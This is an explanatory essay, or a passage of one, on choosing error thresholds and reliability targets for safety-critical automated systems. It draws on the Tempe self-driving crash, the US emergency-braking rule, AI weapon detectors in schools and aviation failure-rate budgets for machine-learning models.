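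Another version of the objection is that small harms should not be added up to outweigh a grave one, so perhaps no number of worrying letters is as bad as a death. This is a strong objection to a ratio based on worry alone, but a much weaker one to the ratios in the table, because false alarms cause a few grave harms as well as many small ones. For example, 2,250 unnecessary colonoscopies cause four or five perforated bowels, which a regulator can weigh against a missed cancer without counting anxiety.

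### One ratio for everyone

People's ratios differ greatly, but Vickers and colleagues reply that a study of a test doesn't need each patient's preference, only a range that covers nearly all of them. Anyone whose ratio is between 116 and about 1,490 should choose A over B and over flagging nobody or everybody, so patients whose ratios differed by a factor of ten could still agree on A. Vickers and colleagues add that a doctor who can't name any plausible threshold has no use for a predicted probability.

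In medicine, patients can also make this choice individually. If software reports a probability instead of a yes or no, women who differ in how much they fear a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy can apply different thresholds to the same scan. Each woman would bear the harm of either mistake, so her threshold should reflect how she weighs the two.

A car can't offer that choice, because a pedestrian bears the harm when it fails to brake, while its passengers and the driver behind bear the harm when it brakes unnecessarily. If passengers chose the ratio, they might set it too low to keep pedestrians safe. The German ethics commission's vaccine argument could justify a single ratio to people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, but not to people who never ride, so a public body should set or at least approve the ratio.

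A system can use a single ratio for everyone and still use different thresholds in different situations. Elkan notes that the harm from an error can vary from case to case, as the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Suppose missing a pedestrian is 500 times as bad as a needless stop on an empty street, and a needless stop is 25 times as bad with a lorry close behind. The car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian reaches 0.2% on the empty street and 4.8% in front of the lorry. Everyone's life has the same weight in both places, but the threshold is higher in front of the lorry because a needless stop there is more likely to hurt someone.

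## When false alarms cause harm

The strict rule's third premise is that a miss is worse than a false alarm. This is easy to accept when a miss is an untreated cancer and a false alarm is another scan, but harder when a false alarm makes a car brake hard in fast traffic or sends armed police to a school. False alarms can also lead to misses, because people who hear too many stop responding and because engineers who fear them may make a system slower to act. A self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had such a delay.

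### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The road was dry and lit, and the car was doing about 71 km/h.

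| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Standing still or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
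| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time its label for her changed, it discarded its record of her movements, so it kept treating her as a new object that would stay still, even as she walked steadily towards the car's lane.

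Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or applying the brakes more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, although nothing alerted her. After that the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

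The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for five of the last six seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's safety failings contributing. An attentive operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian for at least 5.6 seconds. But the design was poor even for an attentive operator who trusted the car until the emergency began. The model driver with a fixed reaction time in Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, longer than the one second Uber allowed.

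The delay alone probably made less difference than the sequence of events suggests. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h. Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h even if it had started braking at once. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, which many more pedestrians survive. The larger failure was that the car tracked an object in the road for more than four seconds without slowing down.

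The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, because the combination removed layers of protection.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software drove. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo's system, but in a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down greatly.

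After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake to soften a collision and left Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms. That suggests the delay had done very little to prevent them, although Uber was by then testing at no more than 40 km/h, and false alarms may be harder to avoid at higher speeds.

### Braking for nothing

Uber's engineers had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, the company's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

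The danger to the car behind depends heavily on how hard the first car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 80 km/h and the first makes an emergency stop for a shadow. If the second driver brakes just as hard but 1.15 seconds later, the cars must start almost 26 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at only 0.25 g (a quarter of the strength of gravity) and the second driver brakes fully after the same delay, the cars get less than 4 metres closer.

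The US rule on automatic emergency braking uses 0.25 g as its limit for false alarms. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 for systems that apply the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. The text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, tests for both kinds of error:

- **Missed pedestrians.** The car must warn the driver and avoid hitting a dummy. Some tests take place in light of 0.2 lux or less, roughly that of a full moon, with the headlights on low beam and then on high beam. The car must avoid an adult crossing in the dark from any speed between 10 and 60 km/h.
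- **False activation.** The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and then between two parked cars. In neither case may the system add 0.25 g or more to what the driver's own braking would produce.

The rule's false-activation tests are much weaker than its other tests. They cover two scenes, both in daylight, and the rule sets no limit on how often a car may brake needlessly on ordinary roads. The pedestrian tests also have gaps. The test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars is run only in daylight, and none of the tests are run in rain or fog.

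The rule applies to new cars from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying it until September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the extension unnecessary. Carmakers have sued to block the rule. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report, their trade group says that without substantial changes the rule would make cars brake unpredictably, and that stopping from 100 km/h for a vehicle ahead is unrealistic.

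The trade group has an interest in a weaker rule, but its complaint has some basis in physics. A car braking at about three-quarters of the acceleration of gravity must start 0.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle at 40 km/h and 1.8 seconds before at 100 km/h, plus the time the brakes take to build up. In that extra second the pedestrian may step back or the car ahead may turn off. A system that must stop from higher speeds therefore has to decide on weaker evidence, and it will brake needlessly more often unless its sensors and predictions improve. The rule makes some allowance for this. In its tests above 80 km/h, a machine presses the brake pedal moderately one second after the warning, and the system only has to supply the rest of the braking.

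Delaying the standard also causes harm. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, building cars without it for two more years could lead to about 700 more deaths over the life of those cars, or fewer if some manufacturers meet the standard early. In a 2023 statement published by Automotive World, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said that existing pedestrian braking systems reduced crashes in daylight and on lit roads but had virtually no effect on unlit roads at night, where more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes occur.

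Nobody can weigh those 700 lives against the harm from needless braking without knowing how often such braking happens. The evidence so far is mostly complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency has been investigating 18 reports of Freightliner lorries braking with no obstacle ahead, some of which came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Other lorry drivers have described their vehicles braking for the shadow of a bridge or a guardrail on a bend. These complaints show that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs per mile.

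### Alarms that people stop answering

The braking rule prohibits manufacturers from giving drivers a switch that turns the system off, with exceptions such as police cars and towing, so that annoyed drivers don't disable it. However, no rule can make a person pay attention to a warning, and most warnings about rare hazards are false, as with the hypothetical detectors A and B.

In laboratory experiments published in 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about nine participants in ten answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. If half the alarms were true, they answered about half of them. The rest tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

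If hospital staff behaved this way, detector B would save more people than A, although it misses more hazards. Of the 540 hazards that detector A flags, staff would act on only 5.2% (the share of its alarms that are real), or 28. Detector B flags 480, and staff would act on 13.9% of them, or 67. For a detector with TP true alarms and FP false ones, the number of hazards that people act on is

TP × TP ÷ (TP + FP)

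Lowering the threshold raises this number only if the additional alarms are real at least half as often as the existing ones. This condition is much stricter than the cost ratio's, because each extra false alarm now weakens the response to every real alarm.

The laboratory is an extreme case, because students there lose little by ignoring an alarm and usually cannot check whether it is true. The reviewers in the GEMINI study, whose job was to review flagged images, still found cancers even though nearly all the extra mammograms that AI flagged were false alarms. A nurse with six patients and a beeping monitor at each bed is closer to the laboratory case.

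False alarms can also make people trust a system less when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared automated aids prone to false alarms with aids prone to misses. Misses made people rely less on the aid when it was silent. False alarms did that too, and also made people respond less well when it sounded, so they hurt overall performance more. This is direct evidence against the third premise, at least when the person monitoring the alarm has other work to do.

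A system that gives many false alarms can still miss most real cases, so a high rate of false alarms does not prove that it errs on the side of safety. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, and the test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model flagged 6,971 of the stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, so about one alert in eight was real, and it missed two-thirds of the cases. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts. The false alarms took up staff time and could have led to antibiotics for people who did not need them. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version.

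### Weapon detectors in schools

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which watches ordinary security cameras for guns, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as he ate Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. Omnilert's staff review the software's alerts before passing them to schools. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 pm, and school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. Allen told WMAR (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*) that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

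The software's mistake was only the first step, and people had corrected it within two minutes. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the state's inspector general for education found the alerts flawed because staff who enlarged the picture or watched the video on a phone could overlook the cancellation. The inspector general advised the district to show everyone alerts in the same format, through the company's app, and to hold training twice a year, according to The Banner.

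The inspector general also found that Omnilert's reviewers filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flags would reach the district and fewer than four would require police. Some of the others were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were errors. According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that Allen had a gun, but nobody should read such a score as a true probability when so few alerts turn out to matter.

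Omnilert's software has also missed a gun. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The system was running, but the company told Undark that the gun was never visible to the cameras connected to it (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). If so, a lower detection threshold would not have helped. More cameras or metal detectors might have, but the school had no metal detectors.

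The gunman fired ten shots in 17 seconds. At Kenwood, the police took six minutes to arrive after the principal's report. An alert that brings police six minutes after a gun appears may prevent little harm, and the harm of a miss includes only what an alert could have prevented. An alert can prevent more if it starts a lockdown, or if somebody sees the gun well before the shooting. But a school that weighs a false alarm against all the harm of a massacre overestimates the harm of a miss, and will accept too many visits by armed police.

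Other detectors have made similar errors. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes software caused the middle school's lockdown even though the company's analysts check every alert. The company has published little about its error rates, Jacobs adds. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school that had agreed to help train a different system and switched it off after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns. But in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Carder (2026) cites a district whose system identified six real firearms. Undark found little or no evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting, though shootings are so rare that this would be hard to show even for a system that worked.

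### Separate thresholds for alarms and actions

Alarms and automatic actions need different thresholds, even when the same software triggers both. An alarm prompts a person to look, but an automatic action takes effect before anyone has checked.

Suppose, with invented figures, that missing a gun that staff could have acted on is 10,000 times as bad as making an analyst look at a harmless picture, and that an armed stop of an innocent teenager is 500 times as bad as making the analyst look. By the cost formula, the software should send the picture to an analyst if the chance of a gun is above 0.01%, and the police should go only if it is above 4.8%. A system with a single threshold for both decisions would either send police to hundreds of harmless children or fail to show analysts pictures they should have seen.

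The formula needs a correction for alarms because it treats every unnecessary check as equally harmful. Checking the thousandth picture of the day does more harm than checking the first if the analyst has stopped concentrating. Whoever sets the alarm threshold must therefore keep the total number of alarms within what people can check attentively. Automatic braking has no such limit because it doesn't depend on a person's attention, but each of its mistakes does its full harm.

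A warning also differs from automatic braking in that it is useful only if the person has time to respond. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The 1.1 seconds between them is about what the fixed-reaction driver needs to begin braking. Uber's software sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to use, and relied on the driver to act when only the machine was fast enough. The US braking rule limits needless braking but not needless warnings.

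### Responding in stages

A system that can only do nothing or brake hard must choose one point at which to switch. Milder responses in between reduce the harm from both kinds of error. These invented figures show the harm from three responses to a possible pedestrian, where 1 is the harm of slowing gently for nobody:

| Response | Pedestrian present | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 |
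| Slow gently | 400 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 100 | 40 |

If the car can only carry on or brake hard, it should brake hard once the probability of a pedestrian passes 4.3%. If it can also slow gently, it should do so from 0.17% and brake hard only from 11.5%. It then makes fewer unnecessary hard stops and slows for some pedestrians it would otherwise have ignored. At a probability of 2%, the expected harm is 20 from carrying on, 41 from braking hard and 9 from slowing gently.

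Slowing early would probably have helped in Tempe. The software could not classify the woman consistently, but it had detected something in the road, and a label that keeps changing is a reason for caution. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. If it had then braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have reached the point of impact about a second later, at 37 km/h instead of 63. In that second the woman would have walked further across the lane, perhaps out of the car's path. The software would also have had more time to check the hazard, so a delay in the hard braking would have mattered less.

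The harm from slowing early depends on how often labels change for harmless objects. A car that slows for every plastic bag will hold up traffic and annoy its passengers, and other drivers may overtake it dangerously. Engineers can measure how often these label changes happen on recorded drives before they set the lower threshold. Slowing gently also works only when there is time, so it does little for a child who runs out from between parked cars.

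A second sensor can reduce false alarms by checking the first without delay. If both must agree before the car brakes, false alarms fall and misses rise, and if either can trigger the brakes, the reverse happens. A staged design can use both rules, slowing the car gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and braking hard when the other confirms it. This works only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Radar can confirm what a camera sees in glare, but Omnilert's reviewers look at the same footage as its software. They can recognise that a supposed gun is a bag of crisps, but they cannot see a gun that no camera has caught.

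## From permitted harm to an error rate for the model

Accuracy requirements for self-driving cars and scan-reading systems are mostly based on how well people do those jobs now. Aircraft engineers start from the amount of harm society will permit. They set a limit for the whole aircraft and divide it among the parts. For a machine-learning model, that limit is an error rate. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on whether errors are independent. Wrongly assuming that they are can make a system look billions of times safer than it is.

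### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities set stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. A failure that slightly adds to the crew's work may happen once in a thousand flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), according to a summary of European guidance by the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines this rate as an average over the working lives of all aircraft of the type.

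According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Engineers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each failure gets a hundredth of the allowance. The 100 is a round number, so 10⁻⁹ is a reasoned convention. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. If every failure occurred at its limit, any one of them would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet, but all 100 together would cause about nine accidents.

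Designers divide each limit among a system's parts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the faults that could cause it. Where any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure, their probabilities add up, so ten parts that share a limit of 10⁻⁹ equally get 10⁻¹⁰ each. Where two faults must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the faults are independent. For example, two independent instruments that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour have a 1 in 10 billion chance of both failing in that hour. Engineers can therefore meet a limit of one in a billion with parts that are each far less reliable.

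Pai explains that aviation rules assign no failure probability to ordinary software and instead require more rigorous development where an error could do more harm. This approach suits a trained model badly because nobody wrote the model's rules, so nobody can check them one by one. However, engineers can estimate its error rate, and Pai expects regulators to require both rigorous development and a numerical target.

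Other industries use a similar scale of four "safety integrity levels". The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need only level 1, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls would need level 4.

### From deaths per hour to misses per decision

The same method can be applied to a car. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk by an engineer who leads a research project on dependable vehicles, takes the harm that human drivers cause as the permitted level. Americans suffer about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ road deaths per hour of driving, or one in 1.8 million hours. Lala supposes that in easy conditions, such as a motorway in daylight, a car must make one safety-critical decision every six minutes. An example is deciding whether an object ahead is a plastic bag or a person. To match human drivers, the car may then get this wrong

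5.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per decision,

or about once in 18 million. In city traffic, at night or in snow, Lala assumes 100 such decisions an hour, which lowers the limit to 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or once in 180 million. Engineers usually consider a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% excellent. These rates are about 1,800 to 180,000 times too high.

Most of that alarming gap may come from what the calculation leaves out. A published miss rate usually counts single images, but a car records many images of a pedestrian before it reaches her, so the system can miss her in one and still detect her in another.

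A miss rate also applies only to real hazards, whereas Lala divides the permitted deaths among all the decisions, including those about plastic bags. And he treats every miss as a death, although the pedestrian may step back, another sensor may detect her or the crash may be minor. A fuller version is

permitted miss rate = permitted deaths per hour ÷ (real hazards per hour × chance that a miss kills)

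Suppose that one critical decision in 100 involves a real person in danger and that one miss in ten is fatal. The permitted miss rate would then rise a thousandfold, to 0.0055% in easy conditions and 0.00055% in hard ones. The rates that engineers call excellent would still be between 2 and 180 times too high. Both assumed figures are invented, and a developer would need the real ones to calculate the actual gap.

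Other corrections make the limits stricter. Lala assumes that all road deaths result from failures of perception. If only a third do, a machine must miss a third as many hazards as his limits allow to match people's perception. He also thinks that difficult driving may require a critical decision every few seconds. One every three seconds would be 1,200 an hour, which would make his limit for hard conditions twelve times stricter. He also uses a single death rate for both settings, though people's rate is surely different on a sunny motorway and in a snowy city at night, so neither limit shows how accurate a machine must be to match people in that setting.

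Lala's calculation is still useful as a warning that we can't estimate deaths from a developer's quoted miss rate of 0.1% without also knowing how many hazards the system meets per hour, how many looks it gets at each one, and how likely a miss is to kill.

### An aircraft braking system, step by step

Pai supplies most of these missing numbers for the aircraft system described earlier, in which a camera looks for No Entry signs during taxiing and the software warns the pilots. The method runs from the safety objective to the model as follows:

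1. **Rate the failure.** Pilots look for the signs themselves, and the alert is an extra protection in case they are distracted. A missing alert therefore counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. **Find the model's share.** Pai starts from another team's fault tree, which allows missed signs 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets about two signs on an average four-hour flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.
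3. **Count the looks.** The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second squared. It therefore needs about 66 metres to stop. The camera has to detect signs from at most 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for looking. That is time for twelve images at ten a second.
4. **Choose a confirmation threshold.** The software reports a sign when the model has detected it in at least six of the twelve images, so seven misses lose the sign.
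5. **Solve for the miss probability per image.** If the model misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of losing the sign is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ. C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves a margin for error.
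6. **Set a tolerable miss ratio.** At 10%, the model misses 1.2 images of each sign on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Pai adds the two and divides by twelve, which gives 18.7% as the largest share of a sign's images that the model should miss.
7. **Turn the result into a test.** The model must detect at least 90% of the signs in test images that represent the airports where it will work.

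So a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the system becomes a limit of 1 in 10 for the model, which is 500 times looser, because most of the safety comes from looking twelve times.

The tolerable miss ratio is the least useful of these numbers. It permits at most two misses in a sign's twelve images, but a model that misses 10% of images at random would exceed that limit for about one sign in nine. If engineers enforced the ratio for every sign, they would reject a model that meets the main requirement.

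The choice of six images out of twelve also matters more than it seems to. Requiring fewer detections makes the job easier for the model, but it also makes false alerts more likely. In this table, the last column supposes that the model wrongly sees a sign in 10% of images that contain none, and that the aircraft taxis for ten minutes, which is 500 separate groups of twelve images:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss rate per image | False alerts in ten minutes |
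|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 12% | 0.27 |
| 7 | 8% | 0.025 |

At Pai's threshold, the crew would get a false alert on about one taxi in four and would soon learn to ignore the alerts. Pai derives the requirements only for scenes that contain a sign, and concedes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. A complete version would limit both kinds of error, then look for a threshold that satisfies both limits.

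### Errors that come together

The same arithmetic produces results nobody should believe. Suppose a missed sign could cause a disaster, and the limit were one missed sign in a billion. By the formula in step 5, a model that missed 2% of images would still pass. This would mean that a good image classifier and a dozen photographs were enough to close the gap between machine learning and aviation.

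The mistake is to assume that the misses are independent. Suppose a camera photographs a pedestrian ten times and the model misses her in 1% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 something makes the person invisible to the model in every image, such as a dark coat against an unlit hedge. The chance of missing her in all ten is then at least 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times higher. Taking 100 images instead of ten would not bring it below 10⁻⁴.

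An ordinary accuracy test, which counts images, would not reveal the hopeless encounters because they account for only 0.01 percentage points of the 1% miss rate. Testers have to count encounters in which the model missed the person every time. The next section covers how many encounters that takes.

Pai accepts that the twelve images are not independent. They show the same scene a tenth of a second apart, and the model keeps no memory between them and always produces the same output for the same image. Pai defends the formula by arguing that it only sets the requirements, and that engineers must check the finished system on real image sequences without assuming independence.

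This is a sound rule for testing, but it gives us little reason to rely on the 10% requirement. Suppose that glare or dirt hides one sign in 1,000 in all twelve images. A model that missed the sign in only 1% of images would easily meet the requirement, but the system would miss five times as many signs as its limit allows. Conversely, if every sign is too small to read in the first five images and clear in the last seven, the model misses the sign in 42% of images but the system never misses a sign. The error rate per image is a reasonable target for training the model, but only the count of missed signs shows whether the system is safe enough.

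Aviation rules are strict about this problem. The FAA defines redundancy as more than one independent means of doing something, and it counts any set of failures as a single failure unless they are shown to be independent. European guidance requires designers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. Under these rules, twelve images from one camera, read by one model, would be hard to count as more than one means of detection. That is acceptable for an extra alert, but preventing a catastrophic failure could not depend on it.

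A different kind of sensor is better protection than another photograph, because it may fail in different circumstances. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and so does a radar. If their misses were independent, both would miss one in a million. If the radar misses one in ten of the pedestrians the camera has missed, perhaps because small children are hard for both to detect, the two together miss one in 10,000. Evaluators therefore need to measure how often the second sensor misses pedestrians the first has missed, and its overall miss rate is a poor substitute.

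Lala is more hopeful about combining sensors to detect an object than to identify it, because identification relies most on machine learning. He suggests research on having several separately built models vote. Such models may still make the same mistakes, especially if developers train them on the same images.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli found in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that further training of a driving controller could make the safety monitor that catches its mistakes less effective. In some cases the controller's own behaviour became safer but the vehicle became less safe. In an invented example, a controller makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and the monitor stops 90, so ten get through. After more training the controller makes only 50, but these are mostly unusual errors and the monitor stops 35, so 15 get through. An engineer who approved this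 update on the controller's record alone would make the car more dangerous, so the monitor needs a new test whenever the controller changes.

### What the National Academies concluded

A 2025 National Academies report compared an accuracy of 97.0%, the highest it cited for an image-recognition program on the standard ImageNet test, with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers often require. It concluded that engineers must design systems that meet this target even though the machine-learning components cannot.

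The 97.0% figure, from a 2019 paper, is flattering because it counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. The program's first guess was right for only about 84% of pictures. The comparison also mixes units, as described earlier, by setting a rate per picture against a rate per hour. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage, because even a program that was right 99.9% of the time would have an error rate a million times too high.

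The committee's reasons for expecting errors to persist are more persuasive than the percentages. A camera may not capture enough information for anyone to identify a distant object in fog. Training data have gaps and wrong labels, and training tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. A model may also learn an accidental clue. The National Academies mention a program that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. All of these faults affect every image of the same scene, so repeated looks do not correct them.

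The committee recommends several remedies. Engineers can add radar or laser sensors for conditions in which cameras fail. They can divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and require higher accuracy where a mistake would do more harm. They can also make the model output an uncertainty estimate, so that the car slows down and takes new sensor readings when uncertainty is high.

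Reported uncertainty can help a great deal, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose a model is wrong about 3% of images and marks 5% of all images as doubtful. If the doubtful images include all but one in 1,000 of its errors, the error rate on the rest falls to about 3 in 100,000. This thousandfold improvement requires slowing down for one image in twenty, and the error rate is still some 30,000 times higher than one in a billion. The model must also mark nearly all of its errors as doubtful, which is hard when an image shows something that the training data did not include.

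Pai derives the model's accuracy purely from the top down, whereas the National Academies also describe designers weighing the cost of collecting more data against the errors that would remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. Their approach is more realistic, because a company can often reach the same level of safety with either a better model or a second sensor. No accuracy figure for the model alone can therefore be right for every car, and a regulator who fixed one would penalise a company that had spent its money on radar.

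### People as part of the system

If extra sensors count towards the target, a human who checks the machine might count too, and Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that they should. The paper responds to researchers who tested how well AI models spot hazards in scientific laboratories, and who called the models unsafe to use because none identified more than 70% of the hazards. Radpour objects that nobody has to rely on the model alone. If a laboratory worker notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, together they miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), compared with 20% for the worker alone. For a tired worker who notices half, the AI cuts the missed hazards from 50% to 15%. Radpour also cites a medical study in which doctors' diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when they had AI support.

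This is a fair criticism of a pass mark for the AI alone. However, the 6% figure depends on the assumption that the worker's errors and the AI's are independent, the same assumption that turned one missed pedestrian in 10,000 into 10⁻²⁰. Radpour concedes that people who trust a machine too much adopt its mistakes, but thinks this is a small problem as long as the AI only advises.

How much of it a pair can afford is easy to calculate. Suppose the worker acts on every correct warning, so that the pair misses a hazard only when the AI misses it and the worker then misses it too. The pair does better than the worker alone if

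worker's miss rate on the hazards the AI missed < worker's miss rate alone ÷ AI's miss rate

In Radpour's example, the right-hand side is 20% ÷ 30%, or two-thirds. Even if the worker becomes much less careful, the pair will still do better as long as the worker notices more than a third of the hazards that the AI overlooks. That is a low demand, so Radpour's argument is a good one for laboratories.

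The same formula gives a very different answer for driving, because people are much better at it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attentive driver misses one serious hazard in a million and the software misses one in 1,000. For the two together to be safer than the driver alone, the driver would have to catch more than 99.9% of the software's misses, after weeks in which it had made hardly any. Uber's operator in Tempe had a clear view of the pedestrian for more than five seconds but was looking at her phone. People are useful backups for a machine that often fails at a task they also find hard, but poor ones when it rarely fails at a task they do well, such as driving.

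Many approaches to safety engineering hold that a system should meet its requirements without human intervention. The National Academies note that AI for medical imaging is generally inconsistent with these approaches because it leaves the practitioner responsible for the patient's safety. The rule makes sense for a car that needs a response within a second, but it is too strict for medical imaging, because a radiologist has minutes to look and can call for more scans. The Swedish screening trial found that radiologists using AI did about as well as pairs of radiologists without it. A regulator who tested the AI alone would not have measured the performance of the combination proposed for use.

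Breast screening also shows why the pair's performance has to be measured and cannot be calculated from its parts. In the NHS study, human arbitration discarded most of the AI's extra detections, which multiplying miss rates would not have predicted. Deaths depend on the whole arrangement, so the standard for approval should apply to all of it. The developer still needs a separate target so that it can decide when the model is good enough to test with people, but meeting that target should not be enough for approval.

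A machine's permitted error rate can depend heavily on whether a person is also checking. The sign detector's limit is 10⁻³ per hour only because pilots are supposed to look for the signs themselves. If they stopped looking, and a missed sign could then lead to a fatal collision, the limit would be 10⁻⁹, a million times stricter. A reliable alert gives pilots a reason to look less, so whoever approves such a system should watch how crews taxi after some months with it, and reclassify the failure if the crews have come to depend on the alert.

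## How much evidence shows that a bar has been met

A limit of one failure in a million is useful only if a test can show that the system stays within it. The rarer the permitted failure, the longer the test has to be. Proving that a driverless car is as safe as human drivers, measured by road deaths, takes hundreds of millions of miles of testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). If the failure rate were 3/*n* or higher, the system would therefore have at most a 5% chance of getting through all *n* trials without failing. When a system does so, statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below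 3/*n*, and they call this the rule of three.

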